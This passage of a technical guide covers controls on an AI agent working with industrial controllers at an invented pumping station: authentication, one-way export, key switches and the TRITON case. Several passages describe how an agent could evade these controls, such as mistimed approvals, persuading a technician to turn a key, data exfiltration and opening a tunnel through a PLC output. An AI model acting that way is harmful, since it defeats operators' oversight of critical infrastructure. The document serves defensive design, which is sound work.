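| A separate identity for the agent | The agent has its own permissions, and logs show what it did | An engineer can still start another agent in a personal session | An account and rules for each agent |
| No agents on engineering workstations | An agent has no direct use of programming tools or saved passwords | An agent on the engineer's home laptop can still operate the remote desktop | Engineers must draft code elsewhere and transfer it |
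| Fresh human authentication for each write | A command fails unless a person confirms it | The agent can still read data and send it elsewhere | A short delay for every change |

Agents the company knows about need separate identities. CISA and its partners, in their December 2025 guidance, ask owners to log an AI system under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine identifiers. But an agent that uses an engineer's session never presents its own identity. Banning agents from workstations is easier to enforce, because the company can allow only listed programs to run there and block the workstation's route to the internet. The company should also check the engineering software, since a vendor may add an assistant in an update.

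Fresh authentication is the only one of the three that can stop a harmful write by an undetected agent, so the station should prioritize it. CISA and its partners recommend multifactor authentication to restrict firmware and logic changes on critical systems, and the station can extend this to setpoints. A code entered at login isn't enough, because the assistant enters the session after login.

The proposed write has to appear on a separate device that the agent cannot control, where the engineer can read "PLC-1 flow setpoint, from 50 to 20 litres per second" and refuse it. If the engineer only touches a token plugged into the laptop, the agent could start a write just as the engineer expects to confirm something else, and the engineer could approve it by mistake. The enforcement point in front of PLC-1 must require confirmation from the separate device, because the agent could tamper with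 a check in the workstation's software.

The engineer may still confirm a bad change out of habit or because the assistant gave a convincing explanation, so this confirmation doesn't replace approval by two people.

### Sending data out instead of letting people in

The vendor in request (b) wants to look at vibration records, which the station could send out without the vendor connecting to GW-1. In the April guide, CISA and its partners describe this as the usual pattern in OT, where systems push data outwards and keep inbound connections to a minimum.

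The station could arrange this in three ways:

| Arrangement | How data leaves | Can anything come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Push-only export | GW-1 starts each transfer, and the firewall blocks connections from outside | Yes, in the replies, if GW-1 acts on them |
| Export through a staging server | GW-1 sends files to a server in the DMZ, and the vendor collects them there | Only if someone takes over the staging server and GW-1 acts on its replies |
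| Data diode | Hardware carries signals in one direction only | Not through the diode |

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend brokered designs, in which an intermediary passes on the data, as an alternative to pushing it out directly. Where data must reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and staging areas that the owner audits. For the pumping station, a staging server is probably enough if the program on GW-1 ignores everything in a reply except confirmation that the file arrived.

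A diode gives stronger protection because no software setting can reverse it, but GW-1 then receives no confirmation that its data arrived. GW-1 can number its messages so that the receiver can detect a gap, but the receiver can't request the missing data. The usual solution is to send everything more than once. Suppose the link loses one message in 1,000 at random. At one reading a second, the receiver would miss about 86 readings a day. If GW-1 sent each reading twice, the receiver would miss about one every 12 days. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so GW-1 should send the copies some minutes apart.

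With any of these arrangements, the supervisor can refuse request (b) and still get the diagnosis. GW-1 exports the last 30 days of vibration data for pump 1, and the vendor's engineer or agent examines the file. If the vendor needs more frequent measurements, a technician changes the setting at the station and GW-1 sends another file. This takes longer than a live session, perhaps a day instead of two hours.

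An export-only connection doesn't allow remote changes at the plant. It rules out the remote installation in request (c), and the setpoint trial in request (a) unless an operator enters each value by hand. It also rules out remote repair, so a technician has to travel to the station if GW-1 stops sending data. At a remote site in winter, that could mean days without vibration data, so the owner may decide to keep an emergency path that is normally closed.

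The exported data needs protection as well. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams remain highly valuable to attackers for a long time. Even flow and pressure readings can reveal how a plant behaves. The export program should send only listed measurements, and the agent should not be able to add to the list. Otherwise, the agent could export the station's network layout along with the vibration data.

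Closing the network route can also shift file transfers to USB sticks. If GW-1 can't download an update, someone will carry it in on one, and the April guide calls removable media a significant route for attackers into isolated systems. GW-1 should apply the same signature checks to a file from a USB stick as to one from the network.

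## Key switches and other physical permissions

The policy engine, the approval service and the firewall are all software, so an intruder who finds a flaw in one may be able to open an unapproved path. A key switch is a physical switch that a person on site turns to enable or disable programming or a connection. Neither a message nor a remote administrator can turn it, so its position stays out of the agent's set in the test for self-approval. How much this helps depends on how the switch is implemented, because many products still rely on software to enforce its setting.

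### Run, remote and program

Many PLCs have a mode switch on the front. The table compares two controller families: the ControlLogix, a common PLC, and the Tricon, a safety controller that now belongs to Schneider Electric. The ControlLogix details come from Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*, and the Tricon details come from Invensys' *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010).

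| Position | ControlLogix | Tricon |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The program runs; nobody can edit it online, load a new one or update the firmware | The program runs; outside systems can only read |
| Remote | Engineering software can choose between run, program and test modes | The program runs; outside systems can also write to variables that engineers have marked as writable |
| Program | Engineers can change the program, configuration and firmware | A connected engineering computer can control the Tricon and load programs |
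| Stop | No such position | The program stops |

The remote position allows more on a ControlLogix than on a Tricon. With the switch at remote, anyone who controls the engineering software can put a ControlLogix into program mode remotely. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix Controllers User Manual* (2012) describes the same behavior for a family of safety controllers. A pump runs the same way whether its controller is in run mode or remote run mode, so a technician who forgets to turn the switch back will see nothing wrong. Rockwell recommends keeping the switch at run during normal operation, with the key removed. The newer ControlLogix 5590 has the same three positions and the same prohibitions at run.

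The run position may not stop request (a). On a Tricon, it blocks every write from outside, but the prohibitions Rockwell lists for a ControlLogix concern programs and firmware. An operators' screen usually has to send setpoints while the controller is running, and a controller that accepts them from the screen may also accept them from an agent. The owner should test this on a spare controller.

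A key on its hook doesn't prove that the switch is at run. On the older SLC 500, the key comes out in any position, according to Allen-Bradley's *SLC 500 Quick Start Manual*. Other switches hold the key in certain states, as the diagrams in Omron's *Guard Lock Safety Key Selector Switch* show. If a switch released its key only at run, the supervisor could check its position by looking in the key cabinet.

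The SLC 500 can also take up to 2.5 seconds to change modes after someone turns the key. Allen-Bradley therefore warns against using the switch as an emergency stop.

### Three designs that look alike

A hard-wired switch blocks writing electrically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009) describes this for the safety systems of nuclear plants. To restrict which equipment a workstation can change, the plant must either disconnect a cable or use a key switch that opens the data circuit or interrupts it through hard-wired logic. One example of such logic in the guidance is an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. One input carries the data and the other comes from the switch, so when the switch is off, the output stays at 0 whatever data arrives.

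The NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software, though software may record the switch's position. The agency has since closed this guidance and incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in July 2023, so designers should work from the newer text.

A firmware-read switch only reports its position, and the controller's firmware determines how the controller responds. The Tricon's switch works this way. Each of the controller's three main processors reads the switch as two bits: 00 for stop, 01 for program, 10 for run and 11 for remote. Run and remote differ by a single bit, so one bad contact could make a processor read remote when the switch is at run, but the processors vote and the other two would outvote it. Voting doesn't help if the firmware on all three processors has the same flaw or if an attacker has altered all of it.

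A virtual key is a software setting, such as the menu that changes a controller's mode when its key switch is set to remote. It can prevent accidents and stop users who lack the right login, but an agent that operates the engineering workstation can change it like any other setting. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2022) reproduces a US defence rule that also distinguishes physical switches from software controls. Staff who move between systems with different levels of classified information may not use a keyboard shortcut to switch, because the separation would then depend on software. They must use a physical switch unless the software is part of a specially approved product.

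| Design | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired switch | Remote commands, stolen passwords and altered firmware | A person at the equipment, or a second route that the switch doesn't cover |
| Firmware-read switch | Remote commands and stolen passwords, while the firmware works correctly | The same, and also flawed or altered firmware |
| Virtual key | Mistakes, and users without the right login | Any person or program that can change the setting |

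A buyer can detect a virtual key by trying to change the mode from the engineering software with the switch in each position. Telling the other two apart is harder, because both block an ordinary write when the switch is at run. The buyer needs a circuit diagram and needs to find out whether the switch would still block a write if someone replaced all the firmware, as only a hard-wired switch would.

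Product descriptions can mislead about whether a key switch works physically or through software. In comments that appear in *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, Invensys, then the Tricon's maker, proposed wording for NRC's safety evaluation that called the switch a "physical interlock". Elsewhere in the same comments, Invensys acknowledged that the switch does not physically disconnect anything and instead "sets 2 bits within the software". NRC accepted both passages.

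The buyer should also ask which ports the switch covers. A hard-wired switch on the network port does not stop a laptop on the serial port from loading a program. If PLC-1 at the pumping station accepts programs through only one port and sends its readings through another, the company could add its own hard-wired key switch to the programming cable. This would block new programs without interrupting the readings.

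### The TRITON attack of 2017

In June and August 2017, intruders used malware called TRITON against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the case in general terms. The intruders moved through the office and control networks to the safety system and changed the firmware of its Tricon controllers in memory. Bugs in the malware then caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators discovered the attack while examining the shutdown. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

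According to the official advisory, as reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, the malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network and a key switch in the program position. The switches on the affected controllers must therefore have been set to program while the plant relied on those controllers for protection. Seven years earlier, Invensys had described the normal arrangement as the switch set to run and the key kept in a secure place.

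The guidance that followed dealt largely with how people handle the key. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove and secure the key, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. In 2022, the FBI repeated the alarm advice and also recommended change management for key positions, regular key audits, locked cabinets for the controllers and an isolated network for the safety system. Schneider Electric's general advice, reposted in IT Weapons' *CISA Releases Seven Industrial Control Systems Advisories*, includes never leaving a controller in program mode.

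Even a hard-wired switch would not have helped if it had been left in the wrong position. The Tricon's switch is read by firmware, so if an intruder has altered that firmware, it may ignore the switch after someone turns it back to run. If a plant finds a switch at program without an approved reason, engineers have to turn the key back and then check the firmware and the program before they trust the controller again. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI noted four years later that older versions were still in use.

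### Bypass keys, write protection and remote-access routers

Safety systems may have a write-enable key, which lets an engineer change the logic, and a bypass key, which suspends a protective function during testing or repair. Invensys' *Tricon Applications in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (2012) describes maintenance staff changing the setpoints of one protection channel while that channel is in bypass. A typical reactor has four independent channels, any two of which can trigger the protection, so the remaining three can still trigger it. The NRC says a workstation should be physically unable to change more than one channel at a time.

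The pumping station in this invented example has only one safety controller. If a technician bypasses the pressure limit, nothing will stop the pumps when the pressure climbs too high. The operators should fill the reservoir and stop the pumps before anyone turns the bypass key. The policy engine already denies the agent any access to the safety controller, so no request from the agent should lead anyone to use either key.

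Hardware write protection blocks changes to a memory chip, usually through a switch or a removable connector on the circuit board. It comes in the same three designs. The sliding tab on an SD memory card relies on the card reader to detect its position and refuse to write. The card will still accept a write from a reader that ignores the tab, even though the tab looks like a hard-wired lock.

Some routers open a remote tunnel only while a local contact is closed. The router described in MB connect line's *Enable your customer to control your remote access* has a built-in key switch that blocks all outside connections at "OFF" and connects the router to the manufacturer's remote-access portal at "ONL". The key separately controls whether remote users can reach the machines behind the router, according to MB connect line's *Can local production staff really control when remote access is allowed*,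 so the vendor can check that the router is online before the operator gives access to any equipment. MB connect line's *Secure remote access with key switch* adds that the router can trigger a light or siren on site during a session. These claims all come from the company that sells the router, so a buyer should test them.

The remote-access device in Lenze's *Switch VPN on/off* has a virtual key and a physical contact. If someone disables the tunnel in the web application, a small messaging connection stays active so that a remote user can enable the tunnel again. If someone disables it at the physical contact, only a person on site can restore it. A company that used only the web application would still have an outbound link that accepts commands while the tunnel is closed.

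It also matters what the contact is wired to. W&T's *Firewall control using switches* describes opening a tunnel with either a simple switch or an output from a PLC. If the station connected PLC-1's output to the router, an agent with write access to PLC-1 might be able to open the vendor's tunnel. An engineer who checks such a router has to trace the wire to see whether it leads to a switch or a PLC.

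A router whose firmware reads the key switch's contact can still fail if an intruder alters the firmware. A key switch that cuts the router's power avoids this, as long as nothing else at the station needs the router.

### What a key would do for each request

For request (a), PLC-1's mode switch should stay at run throughout the trial so that the agent cannot use its two hours of setpoint access to load a new program. If the company also wants a physical permission for the setpoint itself, engineers can connect a second key switch to one of PLC-1's inputs and program the controller to accept remote setpoints only while that key is on. The second switch relies on the controller's program, which the mode switch helps protect from change.

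When an operator turns the second key off, pump 1 must return from 35 to 50 litres per second. PLC-1's own program should make this change at the approved rate of 1 litre per second per minute, which takes 15 minutes. This lets an operator end the trial at any moment without waiting for the agent.

The vendor connection in request (b) suits a key well because it is rare, short and easy to recognise. The operator turns the router's key after the approvals arrive and turns it back when the session ends. The jump host and the recording are still necessary, since the key doesn't restrict what the vendor does while connected. The key also controls only its own router, so if GW-1 has a mobile modem that someone installed years ago, the vendor may still be able to connect when the key is off.

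Key switches are a poor fit for request (c). The mode switch on PLC-1 has no effect on GW-1, so the company would need a separate write-protection switch on the gateway, and a technician would have to turn it for every update. If the company has 40 stations and updates each gateway once a week, technicians would make 2,080 visits a year. At two hours a visit, including travel, that is 4,160 hours, more than two people's full-time work. Staff would soon leave the switches in the writable position, which would remove the protection.

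The company can instead use the switch for the parts of GW-1 that seldom change: the start-up software and the root file that lists the trusted keys. The start-up software checks the rest of the system each time GW-1 restarts. An agent that gained control of the gateway could not permanently add its own key to the protected file, and routine updates would still need the two release signatures. If the protected parts change once a year, the 40 stations need 40 visits a year.

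### One change number for each turn of the key

A key switch allows every change while the key is turned. Suppose the duty engineer turns PLC-1's key to program at the beginning of an eight-hour shift to load the approved logic for a slower start. Loading takes ten minutes, but the engineer forgets to turn the key back until the shift ends. For the other seven hours and 50 minutes, the switch would allow any program from any computer that can reach PLC-1. The enforcement point should therefore keep checking signatures while the key is turned, and the policy engine should deny all writes by the agent until the switch is back at run.

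The agent could also persuade the person with the key to turn it. It might send a technician the message "To clear the fault on PLC-1, turn the key to PROGRAM," which looks like a routine repair step. A physical key switch gives little protection if the person turning it follows the agent's instructions.

The company can deal with both problems by allowing a turn of the key only against an approved change number:

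1. The key holder looks up the number in the approval service, on a device that the agent cannot control. A number quoted in a message isn't enough, because the agent could quote a real number that belongs to another change.
2. The key holder checks that the record names this controller, this switch position and the present time.
3. A second person takes the key out of the cabinet with the key holder, and both sign the log.
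4. The engineer makes the change, turns the switch back and reads the position on the operators' screen.
5. The key goes back into the cabinet, and someone who did not make the change compares the log with the controller's record.

For the new start-up logic, the completed log might look like this:

```
change number:   0417, PLC-1 slower start
key taken:       09:50, duty engineer and shift supervisor
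switch position: PROGRAM at 10:02, RUN at 10:14
key returned:    10:25
program on PLC-1 matches approved copy: yes
```

If the controller also recorded that its key switch was turned to program mode at 16:30, when the key was in the cabinet, someone may have a copy. Manufacturers often supply the same key with many controllers, so the company should find out whether a key from another site fits.

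An alarm on the key's position alerts operators when someone has forgotten to turn the switch back. In a Tricon, the application program can read the position and turn on a warning in the control room whenever the switch isn't at run. That warning depends on the controller's own software, but a spare contact on the switch, wired to a separate alarm panel, would work even if someone had altered the firmware. The alarm should also become more noticeable when the approved time runs out, because operators will stop noticing a light that has been on for hours.

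An automatic time limit suits the router's tunnel better than it suits programming mode. A timer relay can close the tunnel two hours after the operator turns the key, even if everyone forgets to close it. The timer has to be a separate device that the agent cannot reset. A timer that ended programming mode halfway through a load could leave PLC-1 without a working program, so an alarm is safer there.

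Physical permissions cause the most difficulty at unmanned sites. If PLC-1 loses its program at 02:00, a technician has to drive to the station to restore it, and the reservoir may be falling in the meantime. A relay that changes the switch's state from the control room would avoid the drive, but it would also turn the physical key into a virtual one, and the engineers would have to add it to the list for the self-approval test. A station that cannot wait for a technician would do better with a spare controller, already loaded with the approved program, that an operator can start without opening PLC-1 to changes.
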